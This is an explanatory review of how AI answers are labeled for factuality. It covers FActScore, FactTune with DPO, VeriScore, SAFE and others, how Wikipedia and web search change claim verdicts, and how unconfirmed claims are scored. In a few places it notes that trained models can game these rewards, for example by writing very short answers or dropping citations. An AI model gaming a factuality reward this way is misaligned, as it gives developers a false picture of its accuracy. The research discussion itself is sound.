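# Reference sources and unconfirmed claims in labeling AI answers for factuality

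## How does a reference source decide which answer is preferred?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text on almost any subject, but some of it is false. Developers call these errors hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to train the model further on preference pairs. To make a preference pair, the developer takes two answers to the same prompt and marks the one with fewer errors as preferred. The developer then trains the model to produce answers more like the preferred one.

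People are slow at working out which answer has fewer errors. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check short biographies statement by statement. Training takes thousands of answers, so developers use software to compare each answer with a reference source, which is a body of text they trust, such as Wikipedia, web search results or a medical library. The answer that agrees better with the source is preferred. But no source contains every true statement, so the software can neither confirm nor refute some claims. How it counts those claims affects which answers the model learns to produce.

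Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They called their trained models FactTune, and later papers also use that name for the method.

### From an answer to a score

Tian and colleagues began with prompts alone, such as a request for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft or a question about the symptoms of a stroke. For each prompt, they sampled several answers from Llama-1-7B, a small open model from Meta, with enough randomness that the answers differed in their facts as well as their wording. One dataset covered 355 well-known people, with ten biographies of each. The other covered 200 common medical conditions, with six questions about each and six answers to each question. Every person and condition had a Wikipedia page, which the scoring requires.

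FactTune scores answers with FActScore, a procedure that Min and colleagues had published earlier the same year. FActScore splits an answer into claims and then checks them. A second language model (GPT-3.5, in FactTune) does the splitting, and each claim is a short statement that carries one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, since Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information.

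To check a claim, the software searches the subject's Wikipedia article for relevant passages. A model then judges whether those passages support the claim. FactTune uses a small Llama model with extra training in fact-checking for this. In Min and colleagues' version, the search returns five passages of at most 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) each, or about a thousand words in total, however long the article is.

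A careful reader who compares a claim with the retrieved text judges it *supported* if the text backs it, *contradicted* if the text conflicts with it, and *unconfirmed* if the text does neither. An answer has s supported claims, r contradicted claims and u unconfirmed claims.

Tian and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a model-written biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, which is wrong in several places. Splitting it by hand gives roughly ten claims. Against Ma's Wikipedia article as it stands today, they come out like this:

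| Claim in the biography | Ma's Wikipedia article | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ma's birth year is 1951 | 1955 | contradicted |
| Ma's birthplace is Paris | Paris | supported |
| Ma is a flutist | cellist | contradicted |
| Ma is known for playing classical standards | many recordings of the standard repertoire | supported |
| Ma collaborates across genres | a long list of partners, from Bobby McFerrin to Sting | supported |
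| Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | nothing | unconfirmed |
| Ma's career is illustrious | prizes, but no such judgment | unconfirmed |
| Lang Lang is a violinist | nothing | unconfirmed |
| Ma and Lang Lang made numerous bestselling albums | nothing | unconfirmed |
| Ma's musical career began at age ten | performing for audiences at five | contradicted |

So s = 3, r = 3 and u = 4. However, FActScore has only two labels for relevant claims, "Supported" and "Not-supported", and the second covers both contradicted and unconfirmed claims. The score is the fraction of all claims that the source supports, s/(s+r+u), which here is 3/10. It is called the *supported share* below and precision in many papers.

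Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind this score: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three. The list does not include an assumption that the source is complete. Min and colleagues deliberately measured whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true in some global sense. That convention is defensible for a measurement, since anyone who reads the score can also read which source it refers to. It is harder to defend for a training label, because the model is trained only on which answer was preferred, without access to the source.

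### From scores to training

With a score for every answer, Tian and colleagues compared all the answers to each prompt two at a time. The answer with the higher supported share became the preferred one, and they dropped ties. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yield up to 13,320 pairs. The 150 training conditions yield up to 13,500, from 900 questions with 15 pairs each. (The remaining 59 people and 50 conditions served for testing.)

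The label depends only on which answer has the higher supported share, not on the size of the gap. An answer with a share of 0.31 is preferred to one with 0.30 just as it is to one with 0.05, so in a close pair the verdict on a single claim can decide the label. The automatic checker is also weakest on single claims. Min and colleagues report automatic scores within two percentage points of human scores, but these are averages over many biographies, where errors in opposite directions cancel. On ChatGPT's biographies, their best small checker's average was 0.4 points from the human average, but it scored 70.5 out of 100 at identifying individual unsupported claims on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Errors have much less room to cancel in a preference pair, which compares just two answers.

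The last step is the training itself, for which Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), the invention of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers earn high predicted rewards. DPO does without the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a pair with preferred answer w and losing answer l, it minimizes

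loss = −log σ( β · log[p(w)/p₀(w)] − β · log[p(l)/p₀(l)] )

Here p(w) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer w after the prompt, and p₀(w) is the probability that a frozen copy from before DPO gives to the same answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point. At the start p and p₀ are equal, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log(1/2), about 0.69. The loss falls as p(w)/p₀(w) rises relative to p(l)/p₀(l). Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

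Algebra makes the reward model unnecessary. The older approach trains a model to maximize reward while staying close to its starting point. The best such model gives each answer its starting probability times an exponential function of the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives β · log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers in a pair share a prompt, so this term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference inside the formula.

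Tian and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers and then ran DPO. Measured again with FActScore, DPO raised Llama-2-7B's share of supported claims from 70% to 90% for people and from 64% to 78% for medical conditions, none of them in the training set. Human raters also found that accuracy in the Llama-1 biographies rose from 58% to 85%, but the team had given them the title of the Wikipedia article to check against. Both results therefore measure agreement with Wikipedia. The trained model doesn't look anything up when it answers, so the source is needed only for labeling.

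Later methods keep the claim-by-claim checking but use the scores differently. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) credit Tian and colleagues with proposing factuality pairs, but they pair only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe two methods that don't use pairs. FactAlign labels an answer desirable if its score is above a threshold set at the model's own average, and undesirable otherwise, and adds similar labels for single sentences. FactGRPO uses reinforcement learning with a reward whose main term is s/(1+s+r+u), which is almost the supported share. Amatya and colleagues retrained five of these later methods, including FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. FactTune was not among the five.

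### Why a claim stays unconfirmed

Amatya and colleagues, who checked claims against web search results, note that a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one. The four unconfirmed claims in the biography of Ma are each unconfirmed for a different reason.

The claim about bestselling albums with Lang Lang is false, but nobody has written a correction, because encyclopedia editors have no reason to list albums a musician did not make. The same is often true of other invented details. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, that human annotators had marked as not supported. Only 13 conflicted with a particular sentence in Wikipedia. For another 7, the evidence against the claim came from the whole page, often from the absence of something that should be there, such as a film missing from an actress's page. Min and colleagues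 call this a "page-level contradiction", though where the page merely lacks the fact, the claim is unconfirmed in the sense used here. Inferring that a claim is false because the page omits it is sound when a true fact of that kind would almost certainly appear. The inference is much weaker for another of their examples, a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which an editor could easily have left out.

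The Sydney Opera House claim is true but missing from the source. Yo-Yo Ma's own website describes his Australian debut there with Bach's cello suites, and Limelight's *Yo-Yo Ma to make Australian debut in 2019* gives the year. To estimate how common such cases are, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 claims labeled unsupported in ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people. They found support for three, including the claim that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. That is 10%, but with only 30 claims the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Wardere's Wikipedia article now mentions the memoir, so the verdict also depends on when the claim is checked.

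Wikipedia's article on Lang Lang describes a pianist, which contradicts the claim that he is a violinist, but the search misses this evidence because it covers only the article on Ma. The search can miss evidence for true claims in the same way. Min and colleagues give the example of the writer Zamfir Arbore, whose place on the staff of the newspaper *Românul* is mentioned in the newspaper's article but not in his own. Even when the search covers the right article, the five passages it retrieves may not include the relevant one. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by their most accurate checker, and in 21 of them the retrieved passages held no direct evidence either way. In another five, other passages led the checker to the wrong verdict, and it gave the correct one when it had only the right passage. The checker was wrong even with the right passage in only one case. The verdict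 on a true claim therefore depends mostly on whether the search finds the supporting text. The probability that it does is called the *coverage* of the source, and both gaps in the source and failures of the search lower it.

No source could establish that a career deserves to be called "illustrious." Strictly speaking, such a statement is not a claim, but the splitting step can pass it on as one. Five of the 30 PerplexityAI statements were subjective in this way. One was praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman that the chatbot had copied from Wikipedia, where it is a quotation from a journalist.

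An automatic checker has little basis for telling these four cases apart, since in each one the retrieved passages don't settle whether the claim is true. Each unconfirmed claim lowers the answer's supported share by the same amount, whether the model invented a set of albums or correctly recalled a concert. How often that penalty is deserved depends on the source and the search. This was one reason Tian and colleagues also built a variant that scores claims by the model's own confidence instead of a reference text. They write that a "key limitation" of scoring against a source is that it "requires access to relevant, high-quality reference texts", and they warn that the method may not carry over to niche domains, where nobody may know which documents are correct and accurate retrieval is difficult.

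## How much does the verdict change between Wikipedia and web search?

The same claim can get different verdicts even when checked against the same encyclopedia, because the evidence found depends on how the software searches as well as on what the source contains. Most published methods search one of four things: the Wikipedia article about the answer's subject, a copy of all of Wikipedia, the short extracts returned by a web search engine, or a set of web pages downloaded in advance.

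### What each kind of search can miss

FActScore and FactTune search a single article, which is cheap and quick. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured about two cents and 40 seconds per answer. Searching a single article also works for claims that don't name their subject, such as "His notable film credits include The Game", an example from *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), as long as the software has already been told whose article to open.

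The method can't use evidence in other articles, as happened with Zamfir Arbore. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which the film's article supports but Flaherty's does not. The method also needs a subject with a Wikipedia article, which many everyday requests lack. *FactBench* (2024) had to match each claim to the five closest Wikipedia topics before running FActScore on such requests.

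Searching a copy of the whole encyclopedia makes the film's article available again. But the software must now pick a handful of passages out of tens of millions, and it can't find anything that editors added after the date of the copy. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of searching a large collection in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. They first checked 293 claims from three fact-checking test sets against small stores that held only evidence selected by human annotators. A single search fetched the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. When they checked the same claims with the same model against the full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. The model received complete evidence for fewer of the Wikipedia claims, and none of the more elaborate search procedures they tried recovered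 the lost accuracy.

A search can also fail because of how it looks up articles. KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), rewards a model partly for the share of claims in its written reasoning that Wikipedia supports. To prepare the training questions, Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the names in each one, then matched them to articles in a November 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Amatya and colleagues later applied the reward to free-form prompts, for which the factuality part looks up articles by title. A question is not an article title, so this part of the reward carried no signal. A larger source would not have helped, because the fault lay entirely in the lookup.

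Two widely used checkers, SAFE and VeriScore, search Google instead of Wikipedia. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone ("the film" becomes the film's name) and drops claims that seem irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining claim, a language model writes and runs search queries, five by default, and then judges the claim on the results. Zhao and colleagues found that this took 28 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer. When Song and colleagues applied SAFE's extraction steps to five texts, the relevance filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

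Song and colleagues built VeriScore as a simpler alternative. It extracts only claims that a source could plausibly settle, and words them so they need no rewriting. It then uses each claim as a search query. A model reads the title, link and snippet (the line or two of text that Google shows under a link) for up to ten results, without opening the pages.

Three annotators used search snippets to judge 320 claims and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. To check whether the snippets were too short, Song and colleagues read the full pages for 15 of the inconclusive claims. That settled one claim, about Google's software framework Angular, because a notice at the foot of the page named Google as its maintainer. Two claims were too vague to check. The team ran further searches for the other twelve and found only weak evidence against one. The sample is small, but snippet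 length was evidently not the obstacle for most of these claims. Some claims would take an expert to piece together, such as one that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned stuffed tigers and that era together.

A live search engine also gives different results from one month to the next. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild*, ran the same queries on Bing two months apart. Only 30% of all the URLs returned appeared in both runs. Average accuracy hardly changed, though many individual verdicts may have flipped.

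Storing web pages in advance lets anyone repeat a check on the same text. AVeriTeC, one of the test sets that Pavlíček and colleagues used, has such an archive for each of its claims. But an archive can only hold pages that a program can download, and about a third of the addresses in Chen and colleagues' searches were out of reach because of paywalls, PDF files or measures against automated copying. An archive built around known claims is also of little use to a developer who samples new answers, because nobody has collected pages for the claims in them.

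### The same claims, checked twice

Amatya and colleagues make the most direct comparison of the two sources. They had six models write biographies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and five versions of it they had trained with different factuality methods. The comparison covers 489 people who have a Wikipedia article. The same model verified each claim twice, once using ten web search results, as in VeriScore, and once using passages from the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

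For the untrained model, the supported share fell from .351 with web search to .140 with Wikipedia. An average biography contained about 28 claims, of which web search supported 12.0 and Wikipedia 5.5. (The shares are lower than 12/28 and 5.5/28 because they average each answer's own share.)

The two sources gave the same verdict on 73% of the untrained model's claims. That sounds like fair agreement, but most of it concerns claims that neither source supports. The published averages are enough to work out roughly how the claims in one biography divide:

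| | Wikipedia article supports it | Wikipedia article does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search supports it | 5 | 7 |
| Web search does not | 0.5 | 15 |

When the reference source changes from web search to Wikipedia, about seven claims per biography lose support and one claim in every two biographies gains it. Across all six models, Amatya and colleagues report that Wikipedia supports only two fifths of the claims that web search supports, while web search supports nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supports.

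Answers lost support unevenly enough in the switch between sources to reorder the models. If every answer had lost the same fraction of its support, the order of the answers would have stayed the same and the switch would have done no harm to training. With web search, FLAME (.338) and FactGRPO (.342) both scored slightly below the untrained model (.351). With Wikipedia, both scored above it, and FactGRPO's difference was statistically significant. KnowRL was significantly worse than the untrained model under both sources. A method called FAITH scored highest under both, but for a poor reason: Amatya and colleagues' version of it wrote "biographies" of about three words, with 0.6 claims on average.

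A developer checking the same biographies would therefore conclude that FactGRPO had worked if they used Wikipedia, but that it had achieved nothing if they used web search. Changing the source moved the untrained model's score by 21 points, whereas with web search only 7 points separated the best and worst of the models that wrote full biographies. But these scores are averages for whole models, and Amatya and colleagues did not test how many preference pairs would reverse if the source changed.

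Amatya and colleagues also found an improvement that remained when they changed the source. They compared the trained model released with FactAlign to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model it started from, on 190 prompts that ask for long factual answers. They scored the answers with F1@100, which combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, and gives full credit for the number at 100. With web search, the trained model gained 2.68 points, with a confidence interval from 1.28 to 4.15. When they replaced web search with 33 million passages from a December 2021 copy of Wikipedia, it gained 3.13 points.

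Under web search, unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. Two differences from the biography test could explain why this gain held up. The Wikipedia search covered the whole encyclopedia instead of one article, so facts found in other articles still counted. The prompts also led to claims that were easier to check. Web search supported about two thirds of the starting model's claims here, but fewer than half of the claims in the untrained model's biographies. Amatya and colleagues did not repeat the biography test with the full Wikipedia index, which would have shown how much of the reordering in that test came from searching only one article.

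### How much of the gap is due to the search?

The biography test changed both the source and the search method. For the web, Google ranked pages from across the internet. For Wikipedia, the software cut one article into 25-word windows and ranked them with BM25, a standard formula that favors passages sharing words with the query, especially rare ones. Some of the seven claims per biography that only web search supported are nowhere in Wikipedia. Others, like the one about *The Devil's Advocate*, are in a different Wikipedia article, which Google can find. Still others may be in the person's own article, but in words that BM25 did not match or spread over two windows.

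This last group could be sizable. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) took claims from the opening sections of articles about people and searched the rest of the same article for the sentences that supported them. The top ten sentences from BM25 included only 66% of the sentences needed, and those from ColBERTv2, a neural search model, included 68%. A language model's wording may well match the article less closely than these claims did, since they came from Wikipedia itself.

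Web search results depend just as much on the query. Chen and colleagues tested this on political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale. When a language model broke each claim into ten yes-or-no questions and the system searched for those, it chose the right rating 33% of the time. When the system searched for the claim as worded, its accuracy was 24.5%, about the same as the 25.5% for a system with no evidence. VeriScore also searches for the claim as worded, but its claims are much simpler than a politician's, so it probably loses less accuracy. A poor query can still miss evidence that is on the web, which leaves the claim unconfirmed, just as a missing Wikipedia article would.

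Isolating the effect of coverage would require using the same search method for both sources, such as comparing Google restricted to Wikipedia with unrestricted Google. The biography test didn't do this, so its 21-point difference is between two complete set-ups. That difference is relevant to a developer choosing between them, but it overstates the shortcomings of Wikipedia's content.

Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence on which set-up comes closer to the truth. They had three people judge each of 786 claims from biographies, using the whole internet, and took the majority verdict as correct. FActScore, which used one Wikipedia article, agreed with the majority on 70% of the claims, and SAFE agreed on 84%. Their own checker starts with a Wikipedia article and runs a single Google query for each claim the article doesn't support. It agreed on 89%. Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's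 result mainly to its narrow source, but the three checkers differ in other ways too, such as whether they rewrite vague claims. The agreement rates also don't separate true claims that a checker rejected from false ones that it accepted.

Surprisingly, one query after checking Wikipedia did better than SAFE's five. Zhao and colleagues offer two reasons. An encyclopedia article gives a fuller account than a set of search snippets, which often lack context. Also, many of SAFE's repeated searches returned the same results or added irrelevant text that distracted the judging model.

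### How often the checker misreads its evidence

Retrieved evidence still has to be read correctly. Amatya and colleagues checked this step by hand on 300 claims, 200 from biographies and 100 from answers to other factual requests. They drew 50 claims from each of the six models, balanced between those VeriScore had accepted and those it had rejected. Two of them worked independently, without seeing the automatic verdicts. For each claim, they read up to ten web results and, for biographies, up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article. Each then judged that the evidence supported the claim, that it did not, or that they could not tell.

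The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the web verdicts, which shows that the task is hard for people too. Where they agreed, they upheld 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. For the other third or so of the rejected claims, the search results contained support that the verifying model missed. With Wikipedia passages, the errors were spread more evenly, and the annotators upheld 76% of acceptances and 78% of rejections.

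If these rates held for all of the untrained model's biographies, web search would support about 17 of the 28 claims in each instead of 12, and Wikipedia about 9 instead of 5.5. The gap between the sources would widen slightly, which suggests that it comes mostly from what the searches returned rather than from misreading. This is a rough extrapolation, because the rates come from claims on which both annotators agreed, which are probably the easier ones, and the web rates include claims from outside biographies.

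The audit checked VeriScore's verdicts against the search evidence, not whether the claims were true. Annotators had to use only that evidence and ignore their own knowledge. If the search found nothing on a true claim, the correct answer was "cannot tell". The analysis counted this as unsupported, so it upheld VeriScore's rejection. The 65% therefore includes an unknown number of true claims, and a developer who reads it as the share of rejected claims that are false will judge the model too harshly. Similarly, an acceptance counted as correct if a search result supported the claim, even if the web page was wrong.

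### Breadth against reliability

The accuracy of web pages matters more as the source gets broader, because anyone can publish one. A mistake on one site often spreads to others, and a checker that finds it in several snippets can't detect that they share an origin. Zhao and colleagues describe a claim involving *City of God* where repeated misleading snippets led SAFE to the wrong verdict. Search results also rarely reveal a dispute. Of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues annotated, only seven had a part that some results supported and others contradicted. That could mean that the web is mostly accurate on such matters, or that its errors go unchallenged. None of these studies counted how often a copied error caused a false claim to be labeled as supported, so nobody yet knows how much of the web's wider coverage is wrong.

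Tests can also overstate how well web search works, because professionals have already investigated some of the claims. On the political claims, Chen and colleagues' system reached 49.0% accuracy when it could read anything except PolitiFact itself. Accuracy dropped to 33.5% when they also excluded other fact-checking sites. It was also 33.5% when they allowed those sites but limited the search to pages from before the claim was made. Much of the system's apparent skill therefore came from finding verdicts that others had published after the claim. The problem is common in this kind of test. In MultiFC, an older collection of fact-checked claims, 83% of claims had at least one page from a fact-checking site among their search results.

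Labelers can reasonably use a published fact-check, which may be the best evidence available. But model answers consist mostly of claims that no journalist has examined, such as where a minor actor went to school, and accuracy on famous political claims is a poor guide to accuracy on these.

Wikipedia has editors and requires citations for important statements, but the cited sources don't always support the claims. Walden and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check statements in 1,485 articles about people against their cited sources. On a pilot set, the model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. About 27% of the cited claims in the body of the articles had no support in the freely accessible sources they cited. The opening sections should summarize the rest of the article, but the rest did not support 19% of their claims. These unsupported claims frequently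 included dates and places of birth and death.

These figures are not error rates, because Walden and colleagues could not check the printed books and paywalled articles on which many Wikipedia pages rely. A statement may be correct and still lack support in any source a program can open. Wikipedia therefore has the same problem with unconfirmed claims as the model answers it is used to judge, and would itself lose points if scored the same way. The figures also show that matching a claim to Wikipedia is not equivalent to tracing it to its origin, since for 82% of the claims in opening sections, the supporting sentences further down the page had no citation to follow.

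So far, the harm from a narrow source is better established than the harm from an unreliable one. Several independent comparisons show that checking against a single article leaves many claims marked as unsupported that people with internet access can confirm. Some false claims surely pass because a web page repeats them, but their number is unknown. A developer could search only trusted websites, but would lose some of the web's breadth. Experts in some fields have already assembled a trusted collection, and *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) tests one of them, the medical research database PubMed, against Wikipedia and Google.

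## How are claims scored when the source is silent?

Some claims stay unconfirmed whichever source a developer picks, so the developer must also decide how to score them. Published systems count them as false, leave them out of the score, or give them partial or full credit. One formula covers all of these rules and makes their assumptions easier to compare.

### One formula for all the rules

Suppose an answer earns one point for each supported claim, nothing for each contradicted claim and k points for each unconfirmed claim, where k lies between 0 and 1. Its score is then

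score = (s + k·u) / (s + r + u)

With k = 0, unconfirmed claims count as false and the score is the supported share, s/(s+r+u). With k = 1, only contradicted claims lower the score, giving the contradiction-only score, 1 − r/(s+r+u). A developer who regards unconfirmed claims as neutral might choose k = 1/2.

Another option is to drop the unconfirmed claims and score the rest, which gives the settled precision, s/(s+r). This seems to avoid choosing a value for k, but it doesn't. Write p for the settled precision, so that s = p(s+r). The general formula gives the same score p when

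p(s+r) + k·u = p(s+r+u)

Subtracting p(s+r) from both sides leaves k·u = p·u, so k = p. Dropping the unconfirmed claims therefore has the same effect as giving each of them a credit equal to the answer's precision on its settled claims. This assumes that unconfirmed claims are true as often as settled ones. An answer with one supported claim, no contradicted claims and twenty unconfirmed ones gets a perfect score. If every claim is unconfirmed, the formula becomes 0/0 and the developer has to choose a score.

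The table applies the rules to two sets of verdicts. The first set is on the biography of Yo-Yo Ma, with s = 3, r = 3 and u = 4. The second is on the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had annotators judge from search results, with s = 176, r = 9 and u = 135.

| Treatment of unconfirmed claims | Score | Ma biography | 320 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as false (k = 0) | s/(s+r+u) | 0.30 | 0.55 |
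| Half credit (k = 1/2) | (s+u/2)/(s+r+u) | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Drop (k = p) | s/(s+r) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Contradiction-only (k = 1) | (s+u)/(s+r+u) | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Giving unconfirmed claims half credit yields the same score as dropping them on the Ma biography only because its settled precision is 1/2. On the 320 claims, the two methods give very different scores, because contradictions are so rare that dropping the unconfirmed claims is almost as lenient as giving them full credit.

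### Why VeriScore has only two verdicts

Song and colleagues' annotators labeled each claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A claim was supported if the search results backed every part of it and contradicted none. It was contradicted if the search results conflicted with a part that none of them backed. All other claims were inconclusive. The annotators found only nine contradicted claims, so Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into an "unsupported" category for VeriScore, which therefore counts unconfirmed claims as false.

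The merger affects few contradicted claims, but it changes what a low score means. In the annotated sample, the search had not settled 94% of the "unsupported" claims. Song and colleagues write that "it is hard to decide whether an unsupported claim is hallucinated" with their system.

The merger is also built into their software. To avoid paying for GPT-4o, they trained a small Llama model on 13,403 of its verdicts, reduced to 9,996 "supported" and 3,407 "unsupported". A developer who uses this checker learns s and r + u, but not r and u separately, so the supported share is the only score in the table they can calculate. A three-way checker was possible, though the evidence on its quality is mixed. VeriScore reports in a footnote that language models did worse when asked for three verdicts, but its appendix shows that GPT-4o's three-way verdicts, once merged into two, gave the most balanced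 results of all the options tested.

VeriScore is more lenient with uncheckable statements because it leaves them out when extracting claims. It keeps claims that describe an event or a state of affairs and skips advice, fiction and opinion, such as a comparison of the pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from stories written by GPT-4, compared with 2.31 from GPT-4's continuations of recent nonfiction books. Three raters made 360 comparisons between its claim lists and SAFE's, and preferred SAFE's only 26 times.

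Whether a statement lowers the score therefore depends on whether it is classified as checkable during extraction, and some statements are hard to classify. One extracted claim was that Germany is keeping its competitive edge in a changing world. Another was that a 2019 journal had published "a systematic review" on sex differences in the effects of nicotine, without identifying the review. The search neither confirmed nor refuted either claim. Marking such claims as unsupported penalizes vagueness rather than falsehood, though that may be reasonable.

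*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same arrangement. It first filters out uncheckable sentences, then gives each remaining sentence one of three verdicts. If parts of a complex sentence remain unconfirmed, the software rewrites those parts as narrower claims and searches again, which reduces u before any scoring rule applies. For the main comparison with other checkers, however, it also merges the contradicted and unconfirmed sentences.

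VeriScore and ElementCheck are evaluation tools, but developers also use VeriScore's rule for training. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning reward based on the share of claims that the retrieved evidence supports. The reward also includes terms for the number of supported claims and for relevance, because a model could otherwise score well by writing very little.

### Third labels that are not neutral

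SAFE has a third label, "irrelevant", which it assigns before searching by comparing the claim with the prompt. The label can be mistaken for a neutral verdict, but it doesn't depend on what the source contains. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE's developers justified it with the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions the Nile being in Egypt. SAFE then searches for evidence on the remaining claims and, as *FactBench* describes it, labels each one supported or refuted, so an unconfirmed claim has no label of its own.

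Song and colleagues tested the relevance filter and found that it makes mistakes. One question asked what richly decorated castles looked like inside and whether a few were especially beautiful. The answer offered Castello Maniace in Sicily as an example, and the filter wrongly removed the claim that it dates from 1232 to 1239. But scoring without a working relevance check has a different problem. Amatya and colleagues found that FactGRPO gives a true claim the same reward whether or not it addresses the prompt. For every method that wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained true claims that ignored the prompt.

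*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) does give partial credit. It presents a system that explores collections of documents and writes reports with citations, and it evaluates those reports by comparing each claim with its cited sources. A claim scores 1 if a source fully supports it, 0.5 if the support is partial and 0 if the sources don't support it. If the software can't retrieve any cited source, perhaps because of a broken link, the claim scores 0.25. A claim with no citation scores 0.3.

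The 0.25 therefore applies when nobody could read the source. If the software reads the source and finds nothing about the claim, the score is 0, as with the supported share. Jia and colleagues explain that an unavailable source is different from a direct contradiction. That is a reason to give some credit, but it doesn't explain why the amount should be 0.25.

These values would also make a bad training reward, because a model could raise the score of a badly sourced claim from 0 to 0.3 by deleting the citation. Nomad uses them only for evaluation, and two other components each have a different policy for claims they can't check. The check on numbers reverses the order, giving 0.1 for an unavailable source and 0 for a missing citation. The component that checks findings before they enter a report gives 0 to any part of a finding that it can't settle within a fixed number of steps.

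### Systems that give unconfirmed claims credit

The checker in *FactBench*, called VERIFY, searches Google and labels a statement "undecidable" if the results don't settle whether it is true. Two annotators examined 570 undecidable statements from 100 answers by four models and found 57% of them factual. Because of this result, *FactBench* gives undecidable statements partial credit, penalizing them half as much as statements that the evidence goes against (k = 1/2).

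That 57% is an average across models, with 68% for GPT-4o but only 51% and 52% for two versions of Llama 3.1. The average may also be too low. Elsewhere in the paper, annotators gave the label "Other" both to refuted statements and to those whose truth they could not determine. If they did the same here, some of the remaining 43% could be true.

*FactBench* uses half credit only to choose prompts. An answer's hallucination score is the sum of its penalties divided by the square root of its number of checkable statements, so that a longer answer with the same error rate scores higher. Ten contradicted statements out of 100 give a score of 1.0, while one out of ten gives 0.32. The prompts with the highest scores went into the benchmark. *FactBench* then compares models on those prompts mainly by the share of statements that are supported, which gives undecidable statements no credit.

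This affected the score of the larger Llama model, which has 405 billion parameters. On the hardest prompts, 68.6% of its statements were supported, compared with 70.1% for the version with 70 billion parameters. The evidence contradicted a smaller proportion of the larger model's statements, but more were undecidable, partly because it tended to use words like "solid" and "exclusive". When it called a Debian guidebook a solid foundation for learning the basics, VERIFY labeled the statement undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guide to the basics, which VERIFY labeled supported. The undecidable label thus mixes unconfirmed claims with statements that are partly opinion, so the larger model lost points for its wording as well as its facts.

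*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a reinforcement learning method, treats unconfirmed claims as neutral during training. A checker gives each claim in a model's written reasoning a support score h between 0 and 1, which FARCA converts to 2h − 1, so a fully supported claim gets 1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1. For an answer with s supported, r contradicted and u neutral claims, the average is (s−r)/(s+r+u). This is twice the half-credit score, minus one, so both scores rank answers in the same order.

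Whether an unconfirmed claim actually gets 0 depends on the checker. One that has learned only to separate supported claims from all others will give an unconfirmed claim a low h, which converts to a score close to −1. FARCA partly guards against this by removing the most relevant sentences from the evidence, checking the claim again and giving the verdict less weight if the score hardly changes. When the evidence is unrelated to the claim, removing sentences should make little difference, so a mistaken −1 would count for less.

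Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, drop unconfirmed claims from their training data. They sample eight answers to each question and check the claims against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia, labeling each one supported, contradicted or "not enough info". The supported claims form a checklist for the question. They use both the supported and contradicted claims to train a small model that predicts whether a claim is true. They leave claims labeled "not enough info" out of both the checklist and the small model's training data.

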